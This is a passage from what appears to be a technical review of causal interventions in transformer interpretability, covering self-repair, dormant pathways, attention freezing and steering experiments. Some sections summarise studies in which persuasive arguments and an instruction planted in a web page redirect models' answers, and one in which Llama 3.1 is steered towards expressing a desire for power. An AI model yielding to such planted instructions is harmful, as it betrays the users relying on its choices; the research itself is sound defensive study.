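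This argument is weak when applied to a network in which every calculation is known. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the network's computation graph as its causal graph. Each internal value is a known function of earlier values, so a researcher can replace that function with a constant and let the rest of the network run as usual. Jain and Wallace did essentially this when they overwrote the attention weights. Every hidden state stayed the same, so the prediction could change only through the weighted average. Grimsley and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter for support, but Wiegreffe and Pinter complained of almost the opposite, that Jain and Wallace had changed attention while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

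Causal chains are not a serious obstacle either. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that Woodward's requirement to hold all other variables fixed defines a direct cause. A cause that works through intermediate steps is not direct, but it is still a cause, and mediation analysis can measure its effect. Millière and Buckner use the same account of causation to justify interventions on language models.

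Each row of attention weights sums to one, so changing a single weight means either changing others or creating a row that the softmax never produces. A researcher can replace any variable exactly, but the result may be a state that the model never reaches by itself. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can produce internal states that no input could, and that training never taught the model to respond to them coherently. The measured effect is real in the edited network, but whether it is also evidence about the unedited one depends on how the later components react.

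### Self-repair

In an early example, Wang and colleagues studied the circuit that completes "John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". When they removed the heads that copy the name, other heads started copying it. The drop in performance therefore understated how much the original heads contributed.

Rushing and Nanda report that these backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so when given the residual stream that the original heads normally read. This suggests that the backup heads respond to a signal that a name needs copying. The original heads normally act on this signal first, and may also signal that the name has been copied. When they are missing, a later head can still act on the original signal. However, Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, seem to have no backup.

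McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect of its output on the logit of the model's preferred next word, excluding any response from later layers. They compared this to the total effect of replacing that output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

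For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information they need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout.

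McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show two ways in which an ablation can have no effect. Let $u$ be the input, let an early component output $x = u$, and let a later component add $f$:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

In erasure, the later component always cancels the early one ($f = -x$), so $y$ is always 0. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but the early component normally determines the output only in self-repair.

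The Chinchilla model did both to some extent. Its late MLPs usually lowered the logit of the preferred word, and lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that word was ablated.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the model's prediction of the next word.

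Some of this compensation doesn't involve any component taking over. Before producing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a normalisation factor proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. With $S$ as the factor before ablation, $S'$ as the factor afterwards and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ as the change in the head's direct effect, the change due to this alone is

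$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so the ablation understates the head's contribution by 38%. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and the head would appear to have lowered it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard this as a rough figure.

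Self-repair is a smaller problem for finding important heads than for measuring exactly how much they matter. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after partial compensation. But heads near the cut-off for importance can easily be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda measured only direct effects on the next word, so it is unclear how far their results apply to heads that mainly pass information to other heads.

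### Correction between layers

The models in these studies are old now, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in newer ones, which occurs in normal operation as well as after ablation. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over about 100,000 tokens was roughly −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model.

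This happened in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The GPT-2 result matters because the indirect-object circuit and much other evidence about how heads work together come from GPT-2. Even the newer models are not the latest, and Llama 3.1 8B, which Patrawala and colleagues studied most closely, dates from 2024.

To check that a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly, in a nearly linear relationship. When the researchers removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction, as self-repair would predict. They caution that such extreme settings are unnatural.

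The correction is selective. For a small change $\Delta$ to the residual stream along certain directions, the next layer adds approximately $\lambda\Delta$, leaving a total of

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\Delta$$

Where a layer was correcting the previous one, the values of $\lambda$ for the strongest parts of the previous layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore removes some changes almost completely and enlarges others by about half. An attention edit could make the edited heads carry exactly the intended information and still appear to fail if that information lies along a direction that the next layer removes.

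### Overdetermined effects and broken chains

An ablation can also miss a cause when no other part of the model changes in response. Suppose two heads both copy the right name in the normal run, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. This case differs from self-repair because both heads were already active before the ablation.

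Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea of causation behind most interpretability experiments, which test whether the output would differ without a component. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed this idea of causation, accepted that something can be a cause without passing that test. Mueller argues that researchers have adopted the test without paying enough attention to its exceptions.

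A second problem concerns pathways with several steps. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, a researcher may show that early heads change where a late head reads, and that the late head changes the answer. The early heads may still not change the answer, because they may have other effects that cancel this one, so the researcher also has to test the whole chain.

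Keeping only the components that affect the final output can also leave out part of the mechanism. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. Their circuit included an attention feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained what activated that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the model's answer, and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

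### Dormant pathways

The opposite error is to credit a component that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction within a component's activations. They combined two kinds of direction:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but no later component reads it.
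- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Patching either one alone does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to move the dormant one. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on the input 1 with values patched in from a run on the input 5.

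| Patch | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, each in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. The last patch spreads this difference over both units, changing each by 2. Because $h_2$ counts double, the output rises by 4, the same amount as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. The researcher therefore can't tell from the output alone which of the two explanations is better.

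Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched automatically for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They ran one search in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed.

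| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar, so the direction probably carries the position of the names. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part that later components cannot read, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The search also found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, so its success is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

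In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They show that the test in the second row can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, even though $h_3$ carries the input. The MLP patch also changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

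Their criticism of the test is right, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with the whole activation. Patching all three units of the small network gives 5, the same result as patching $h_3$. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP activation did not have the effect that patching the single direction appeared to have. The low 4.2% is also less reassuring than it seems, because several components share this task, and Makelov and colleagues note that three with effects of that size would be enough to reliably change the answer.

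These experiments did not edit attention, but an attention edit could activate an unused pathway more simply, by making a normally idle head read something. This may be why, in the comic-strip experiments, redirecting heads with little tendency to follow the panels partly worked.

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in singing in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the birds recovered. The sudden loss had disturbed downstream circuits, which made the region look more essential than it was.

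### Replies to the objection

Researchers have proposed several ways to make interventions more reliable, and each helps with only some of these errors.

The simplest remedy is to replace a head's output with an average or with its output on another prompt, instead of zero. Rushing and Nanda compared all three in one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor shrank on 100% of these tokens with zeros, 98.75% with averages and 90.66% with outputs from other text. More natural replacements therefore reduce this distortion but don't remove it, while freezing the factor at its original value does. Neither method stops backup heads from taking over. McGrath and colleagues found the 70% compensation even though they used outputs from other prompts. Path patching can prevent the takeover by holding later components fixed, but this also excludes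 any normal effects that pass through them.

Smaller edits keep the model closer to its normal states, which should help if a dormant pathway needs a strong push to become active. They don't help when the response is proportional to the size of the edit. In the three-unit network, half the misleading patch produces half the misleading effect. Likewise, a layer that cancels changes along some direction cancels small changes as completely as large ones, as long as the linear approximation holds. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction begins to weaken once a layer's contribution exceeds twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why some steering methods have to amplify a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed value. An edit that strong may overcome the correction, but it is much more likely to activate something the model never normally uses.

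Intervening on several components at once is the best answer to overdetermination and backup heads. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side would have hidden how much the mice depended on the two sides together. In a language model, it is hard to know which heads to remove together. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 possible pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Removing more heads also causes more general damage, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing equally large sets of other heads. Joint interventions also do not help rule out dormant pathways, since editing more heads creates more opportunities to activate one.

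Researchers can also check whether the edited states resemble natural ones. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the layer 8 MLP contributed to the direction that controls which name the copying heads attend to. Normally this contribution differed only slightly between the two name orders. After the patch, the difference was large and reversed, which showed that the patch was unnatural. For an attention edit, a researcher could compare the edited heads' outputs and the residual stream in later layers with those from ordinary prompts.

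This check is most useful for detecting dormant pathways. It can easily miss self-repair, because a backup head that takes over may be doing what it does in other text. It can also raise false alarms. In the three-unit network, the correct patch to $h_3$ gives the state (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to run further tests, such as patching the whole component, but it doesn't by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

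## Does the effect pass through the attention pattern or through what the heads carry?

A direct edit to a head's attention scores changes how much that head reads from each token, but it can then change later layers' attention patterns, the content their heads carry, or their MLP outputs. Persuasive prompts and steering vectors can affect everything the model computes from the residual stream, so even their first effects could pass through any of these routes.

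### Freezing and replaying attention patterns

Two tests separate these routes. In a freezing test, the researcher applies the intervention but keeps the attention patterns from a run without it, so any remaining effect does not depend on a change in attention. In a replay test, the researcher records the patterns that the intervention produces and imposes them on a run without the intervention, so any effect comes from the changed attention patterns alone. In terms of mediation analysis, the attention pattern is the mediator, and the freezing test measures the direct effect while the replay test measures the indirect effect.

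| Effect that remains when patterns are frozen | Effect that replayed patterns reproduce | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Most | The attention pattern |
| Most | Little | Changed contents, MLPs or both |
| Little | Little | Moved attention reading changed contents |
| Most | Most | Either route is enough by itself |

Researchers need both tests because part of an effect can depend on attention weights and values changing together, as the earlier attention-times-value example showed. A researcher who only freezes the patterns and sees the effect vanish may attribute all of it to attention, even though it also required the values to change.

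Freezing the attention pattern of every head shows whether the effect depends on any pattern changing. If the researcher freezes only one head's pattern, the other heads' patterns can still change, so a large remaining effect may pass through them.

### Persuasion through moved attention

Sun and colleagues have the best evidence of an effect that passes through the attention pattern. They studied four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on four-option factual questions. An argument for a wrong answer overturned between 34% and 63% of the models' correct answers. They patched in head outputs from neutral prompts to select one "decision head" in each of three models and two in the fourth. They then patched each head's attention pattern alone. The table shows how many percentage points each patch added to the probability of the correct option.

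| Model | Head | Whole output | Pattern only | Pattern's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% |

In a second task, the models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an added instruction to choose it. The attention pattern alone recovered 83% to 102% as much of the effect as the heads' whole output did.

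These shares come from repairing a persuaded run. In the attention-times-value example, that direction gave attention the smaller share. The results cover only clear cases, because Sun and colleagues kept only examples where the model switched to the promoted answer and preferred its chosen option by at least 10 percentage points both before and after the switch. For Llama, this left 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs.

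The attention pattern matters so much here because the decision heads do little except copy. Sun and colleagues passed the average representation of each option's tokens in Llama through the head's value and output matrices. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's actual output for that option.

### Steering the keys

Sun and colleagues then looked for what makes a decision head attend to one option rather than another. They found that a single direction on each side of the attention score gives a fair approximation. With $x_T$ as the residual stream at the last token and $W_{QK}$ as the product of the head's query and key matrices, the score for position $j$ is roughly

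$$s_j \approx (u_q \cdot x_T)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k \cdot x_j)$$

The first two factors are the same for every option and were positive on the prompts tested. They affect how concentrated the head's attention is, while $u_k \cdot x_j$ determines which option gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues call $u_k$ the option-routing feature.

To test whether this feature controls the answer, they edited the keys in three steps:

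1. They removed the component along $W_K u_k$ from the key of every token.
2. They added a multiple of $W_K u_k$ to the key of the line break that ends one chosen option.
3. They used the edited keys only to compute the decision heads' attention from the last token, and left all values alone.

They aimed the edit at each of the four options in turn, so an edit with no effect would score exactly 25%. The table shows how often the models chose the targeted option when the edit added eight times the feature's normal standard deviation.

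| Model | Factual questions | Choice of web page |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 75.9% | 61.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, both heads | 89.5% | 71.6% |

Two controls had almost no effect. Steering the value at the same line break while keeping the attention weights fixed gave 25.0% in every model and task. Editing the keys along random directions gave between 24.5% and 25.1%.

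The random-direction control shows that the result depends on this feature and not on disturbing the keys in general. The value-only control shows that the feature doesn't change the answer by being copied as content, but it doesn't rule out that other changes to the values could change the answer. Sun and colleagues fitted the feature to reproduce attention scores, so there was little reason to expect it to work as content. The heads read each option's identity along three other directions, and changing a value along those would probably change the answer.

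A more practical experiment also supports the view that the effect passes through the attention pattern. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys, which again affected only attention from the last token. The correction raised accuracy on persuasive factual prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the models' correct decisions on neutral ones. Reversing it made the models more susceptible to persuasion, while training the same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect. The correction was less selective on the web-page task, where it changed 18% to 32% of decisions even when no page contained an added instruction.

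### From content to pattern

The decision heads attend to a different option because earlier processing has changed the representations at the option tokens. To find the source of this change, Sun and colleagues rewrote the persuasive passages so that they no longer named the promoted answer. For instance, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They then ran the model on both versions and patched the output of one earlier attention layer at a time, at the answer options, from one run into the other.

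In several layers this changed the answer. When Sun and colleagues froze the decision heads' patterns, the answer changed much less. When they copied only the altered patterns into an untouched run, that reproduced much of the change. The results were similar whether they added or removed the name's influence. They conclude that the patterns mediate "a substantial portion" of the effect. Including up to four more heads per model generally increased that portion.

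The experiment also shows that a single effect can pass through both routes at different depths. Earlier heads carry content from the passage to the answer options. That content then changes the keys that the decision heads read, which changes where those heads attend. The claim that persuasion works through attention patterns therefore applies to the decision heads and may be false for earlier layers.

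The evidence for the earlier stage is less complete. Sun and colleagues patched eight of the earlier heads together in each model. Naming the promoted answer changes the correct option's probability, and the patch reproduced 12% to 72% of that change, depending on the model and the direction of patching. Because they patched each head's whole output, the test doesn't separate the effect of where the heads attended from the effect of what they carried.

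All of this evidence comes from tasks in which the model must reply with one of four letters, which practically requires some component to pick an option and copy its label. A model that writes a free-form answer may have no equivalent step, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether it does.

### Moving attention within an image

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the attention pattern seems to explain only part of the effect. They studied vision-language models that produce a short run of extra vectors before answering a question about an image. These vectors fill slots between two special markers, and developers commonly assume that they store visual evidence. When Guo and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or fixed vectors, average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in each of the six models. The vectors'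 content is therefore unlikely to explain why the extra step helps.

Filling the slots could instead have helped by focusing the model's attention on the right part of the image. In four of the models, attention to the image was considerably more concentrated during this step than while the model wrote its answer, especially in layers 25 to 27.

To test this, Guo and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly with the extra step but incorrectly without it. They ran the model without the step and changed how its answer tokens divided their attention among parts of the image, in the layers where the concentration had been strongest. The total attention to the image stayed the same. They tried three distributions:

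- In the transplant, they used the model's own distribution from the time when it filled the slots.
- In the random control, they concentrated attention just as strongly, but on random locations.
- In the ideal case, they directed attention to the part of the image that contained the answer.

| Model | Questions | Transplant | Random locations | Ideal target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
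| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The percentages are the share of these questions that the model answered correctly after the edit. Without an edit, the share is zero because Guo and colleagues chose only questions that the model had got wrong.

The transplant's recovery of 36% to 47% was only 3 to 6 percentage points higher than the random control's, and the confidence interval for each difference includes zero. The selection of questions probably accounts for some of the recovery in every column. The model started with a wrong answer each time, so an edit that changed its answer could raise accuracy but not lower it. If the model switched at random to one of three remaining options, it would be right a third of the time.

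Directing attention to the ideal target did 16 to 23 points better than the random control, which suggests the location matters. The samples are small, though, and even with ideal attention, 40% to 51% of the questions were unanswered or wrong. By contrast, when Guo and colleagues kept the two markers and removed all the slots, the same three models recovered 78% to 100% of the gained examples, depending on the benchmark.

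The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that the extra step works mainly by pointing attention at the right part of the image. Attention could still play some role, because Guo and colleagues edited only certain layers and only the answer tokens, and they kept the total attention to the image constant. The test would not have detected a benefit from increasing that total.

### Effects that survive without the pattern

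When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores, the activation steering they tested lost less than a tenth of its effect, so most of the effect must have passed through what the heads carried and through the MLPs.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports another negative result, from biology. Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells, with genes as its tokens. Researchers have used its attention weights as evidence that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov checked this evidence against experiments that silence one gene and record which others respond.

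Attention weights from layer 13 predicted the responding genes with an AUROC of 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple correlations between the genes' activity did equally well, at 0.703. The amount each gene's activity varies from cell to cell was, alone, a much better predictor, at 0.881. When Kendiukhov added attention weights to a predictor that already used basic facts like this about each gene, its score did not improve.

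Kendiukhov then ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships. In the top five or ten heads, Kendiukhov replaced the attention pattern with equal weights on every position and kept the values. The AUROC was 0.704 with five heads edited and 0.703 with ten. The edits did change the model's internal representations.

This is useful evidence against calling those ten heads regulatory circuits, but weak evidence about attention in general, because they are 3% of the total and the rest may carry the same information. Zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 also left the score at 0.704, so the experiment gives no particular support to Kendiukhov's suggestion that the predictive computation lies in the values and MLPs.

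The measure may also be insensitive. The unedited score of 0.704 equals the score of layer 13's attention weights. If Kendiukhov also used those weights to calculate the score after each edit, changes in later layers could not have affected it. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score only to 0.697. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a known regulatory relationship that the method is shown to recover.

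### A weight of 99% on almost nothing

An effect that survives frozen attention patterns may still depend on attention through what the heads carry. An experiment by Fesser and colleagues shows why the size of an attention weight, the content it carries and the importance of the pattern need separate tests.

A single attention head was trained on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens, the correct output was the input itself, so the head had to add nothing, while for others it was zero, so the head had to cancel the input. The first token carried no information about the task, and the head could use it as an attention sink.

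The trained head put 99.29% of its attention on the sink for tokens that needed no update, and 1.22% for tokens that needed one. After the output projection, the sink's value had a length of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.872 for ordinary values. The sink therefore contributed a vector of length 0.063 to a token that needed no update. The other positions shared the remaining 0.71% of the attention and could together contribute a vector of length 0.056 if their values all pointed the same way. A heatmap would show the sink receiving about 140 times as much attention as all the other positions combined, although the two contributions could be nearly the same size.

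A head that attends mostly to one position and outputs almost nothing must have a short value there. Suppose the position receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention and no value is longer than $V$. The other positions can then contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so if the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, the value $v_s$ at the sink must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

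Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink's value and the attention to it separately. The last column of the table shows how much the output changed for tokens that needed no update.

| Intervention | Error on the task | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0 |
| Put an ordinary value at the sink | 0.500 | 0.979 |
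| Move the sink's attention to other positions | 0.144 | 0.500 |

In this head, moving attention from the sink to other tokens has a large causal effect. The sink carries almost nothing, so attending to it keeps ordinary values out of the head's output, and moving the attention mixes them in. An experiment that only zeroed the sink's value would miss this effect, because that value is already close to zero.

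A second toy task shows that a large attention weight on a long value vector can also be misleading. A two-layer model had to copy information from one selected token to every position. Both layers gave that token more than 92% of their attention, and zeroing its value in either layer ruined performance. Fesser and colleagues then replaced the token's value with one from another sequence. Swapping the value in the second layer made the model write the other sequence's information at every position, but swapping it in the first layer barely moved the output toward that information. The model needed both layers, but only the second carried the information in a form that swapping values could transfer.

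In pretrained vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that removing attention sinks whose values were of ordinary size changed the model's later representations substantially, while replacing a sink's value with one from a different image's sink changed them much less. The heads carried something the model used, but it was largely the same for every image.

### When the pattern is the route

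Shifting attention from one position to another can change an answer only if the positions hold different values and later layers respond to the difference. The persuasion experiments clearly meet this condition, because each option's tokens identify that option in a form the decision heads can copy.

Even where this condition holds, an intervention may work some other way. To show that the effect passes through the attention pattern, a researcher needs to show that freezing the pattern removes most of the effect and replaying it reproduces most of the effect. If the explanation is that the model now attends to the right evidence, the effect must also depend on where the attention goes. Sun and colleagues met this requirement by steering towards each option in turn and comparing the results with those from random directions. The transplants by Guo and colleagues have not met it, because equally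 concentrated attention to random places did almost as well.

Tasks that require a model to select something already in its input are the most likely to meet these conditions. The candidates are at different positions, so where a late-layer head attends can determine which one the model chooses.

A direct edit to attention scores changes the pattern in the edited heads, but its effect could pass through later layers as further changes in attention or as changes in the content the heads carry. A researcher can test this by applying the edit while freezing the attention patterns of all later layers. If the answer still changes, the effect can pass through those layers as content alone. If the answer no longer changes, the effect also required later attention patterns to change, so an explanation that mentions only the edited heads is incomplete.

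## Does the edit work through the heads and the redirection credited to it?

Even if an edit works through the attention pattern, its explanation may be wrong. Researchers usually credit particular heads and a particular shift of attention, such as from five speakers in a recording to the sixth. Editing other heads might have worked just as well, and the attention might have come from somewhere else. Das checked both possibilities in audio models, using the recordings of six people speaking in turn.

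### A hundred heads and six speakers

Each recording lasts 33.5 seconds and joins six short readings by different people. Without an edit, the three models described the intended speaker in 6% to 16% of trials. Picking a speaker at random would give 16.7%, but the models' descriptions often matched none of the six. Das compared each description with the transcripts and counted those cases as misses.

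To choose which heads to edit, Das measured attention as in the comic-strip experiments, with speakers in place of panels. With $A_{k,l}$ as the attention a head gives to speaker $l$ when the question is about speaker $k$, its selectivity is

$$\text{Selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{A_{k,k}}{\sum_{l} A_{k,l}}$$

A head scores highly if most of its attention to the audio goes to the speaker in the question. Das then applied the bias described earlier to the top 100 heads. With $B = 10{,}000$, the models described the chosen speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials.

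Das also found suitable heads without using any audio. Each audio model contains a language model first trained on text. Das gave that text model (or, for Qwen2-Audio, a closely related one) six written passages and a question about one of them, ranked its heads, and then edited the heads at the same positions in the audio model.

| Model | Heads found with audio | Heads found with text | One random set | Heads in both selected sets |
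|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3% | 95.0% | 12.5% | 66 of 100 |
| Ultravox | 99.0% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 71 of 100 |
| SALMONN | 90.7% | 80.8% | 15.0% | 74 of 100 |

Two sets drawn at random from the same layers would share only 20 to 25 heads. The heads found with text are good evidence that the choice of heads matters, because Das cannot have fitted the selection of these heads to quirks of the recordings.

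It is less clear which of the hundred heads are responsible for the redirection. When Das edited only the heads that appeared in both sets, the edit steered the models in 97.5%, 95.0% and 77.5% of trials. But random subsets of the same size, drawn from the hundred heads found with audio, averaged 93.6%, 91.7% and 86.4%. Since roughly any two-thirds of the hundred heads are enough to steer the models, the experiment doesn't show that a head works because the model inherited it from text training. Smaller sets were less effective in Ultravox, where the rate fell to 69.2% with the top 50 heads and 28.3% with the top 25.

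The heads might also follow a speaker's position in the recording rather than the speaker. Das could not rule this out for audio, where the six segments always occupy the same positions. In a vision model, Das compared comic panels placed side by side, which scatters each panel's tokens through the sequence, with stacked panels, which keeps them together. Heads chosen on the side-by-side layout steered the model on the stacked layout in 59.2% of trials, compared with 32.5% for random heads. Das calls this result suggestive because 80 of the 100 heads were the same for both layouts.

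### Where the added attention comes from

The natural explanation is that the edit moves attention from the other five speakers to the chosen one. Das tested this in Ultravox by measuring how much attention each part of the input lost. The table shows where the chosen speaker's added attention came from.

| Bias | Other speakers | Prompt text | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 18% together with the sink | |
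| 5 | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 37% | 56% |

At a bias of 5, the edit worked in 98.7% of trials, about its highest success rate. Most of the added attention at that strength came from text and the sink. The natural explanation fits a bias of 2, but steering needs a stronger bias to reach its full effect.

The softmax makes a change like this likely. Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention to the chosen speaker, 10% to the other five together, and 88% to the prompt and the sink. The bias changes these weights as follows.

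| Bias | Chosen speaker | Other speakers | Prompt and sink | Share of the gain taken from other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 88.0% | |
| 2 | 14.2% | 1.3% | 84.5% | 71% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 0.02% | 22.9% | 13% |

Only 10% of the attention was on the other speakers. A bias of 2 redirects most of it, and the extra attention that a stronger bias redirects has to come from the prompt and the sink. The same will happen in any head that attends mostly to something other than the audio.

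Das's measurement therefore shows that the usual description of the edit is wrong about where most of the added attention comes from. The heads could still be involved in tracking speakers, because Das selected them by how their attention followed the question in the unedited model. The attention taken from the other speakers could also matter, even though it supplies only 13% of the added attention. In the example, a bias of 5 almost entirely stops the head from attending to those speakers, which might be essential to the edit.

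Das suggests, but did not run, an experiment that would help: biasing the sink alone and leaving all six speakers' scores unchanged. If this reproduced much of the steering, the edit would work largely by activating heads that are normally idle, as in the earlier three-token example. But changing the sink doesn't specify which speaker to describe, so the question would have to identify one. A second test could keep each head's total attention to the audio constant and only redistribute it among the speakers. If the steering survived, redirection would be enough to explain it.

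### Displaced attention

Das took the idea of measuring displaced attention from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, who studied steering vectors that researchers add to a head's queries. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ changes the attention scores to

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the vector affects an edited head only by raising some positions' scores more than others, which moves attention between them.

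Luo and colleagues define a head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention in the unedited model. On prompts of about 250 tokens, this set usually contained fewer than 30 tokens. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards expressing a desire for power while it responded to unrelated prompts. In 31% of the combinations of head and generation step they measured, the focus set lost at least a tenth of its attention, and in 10% it lost at least a quarter.

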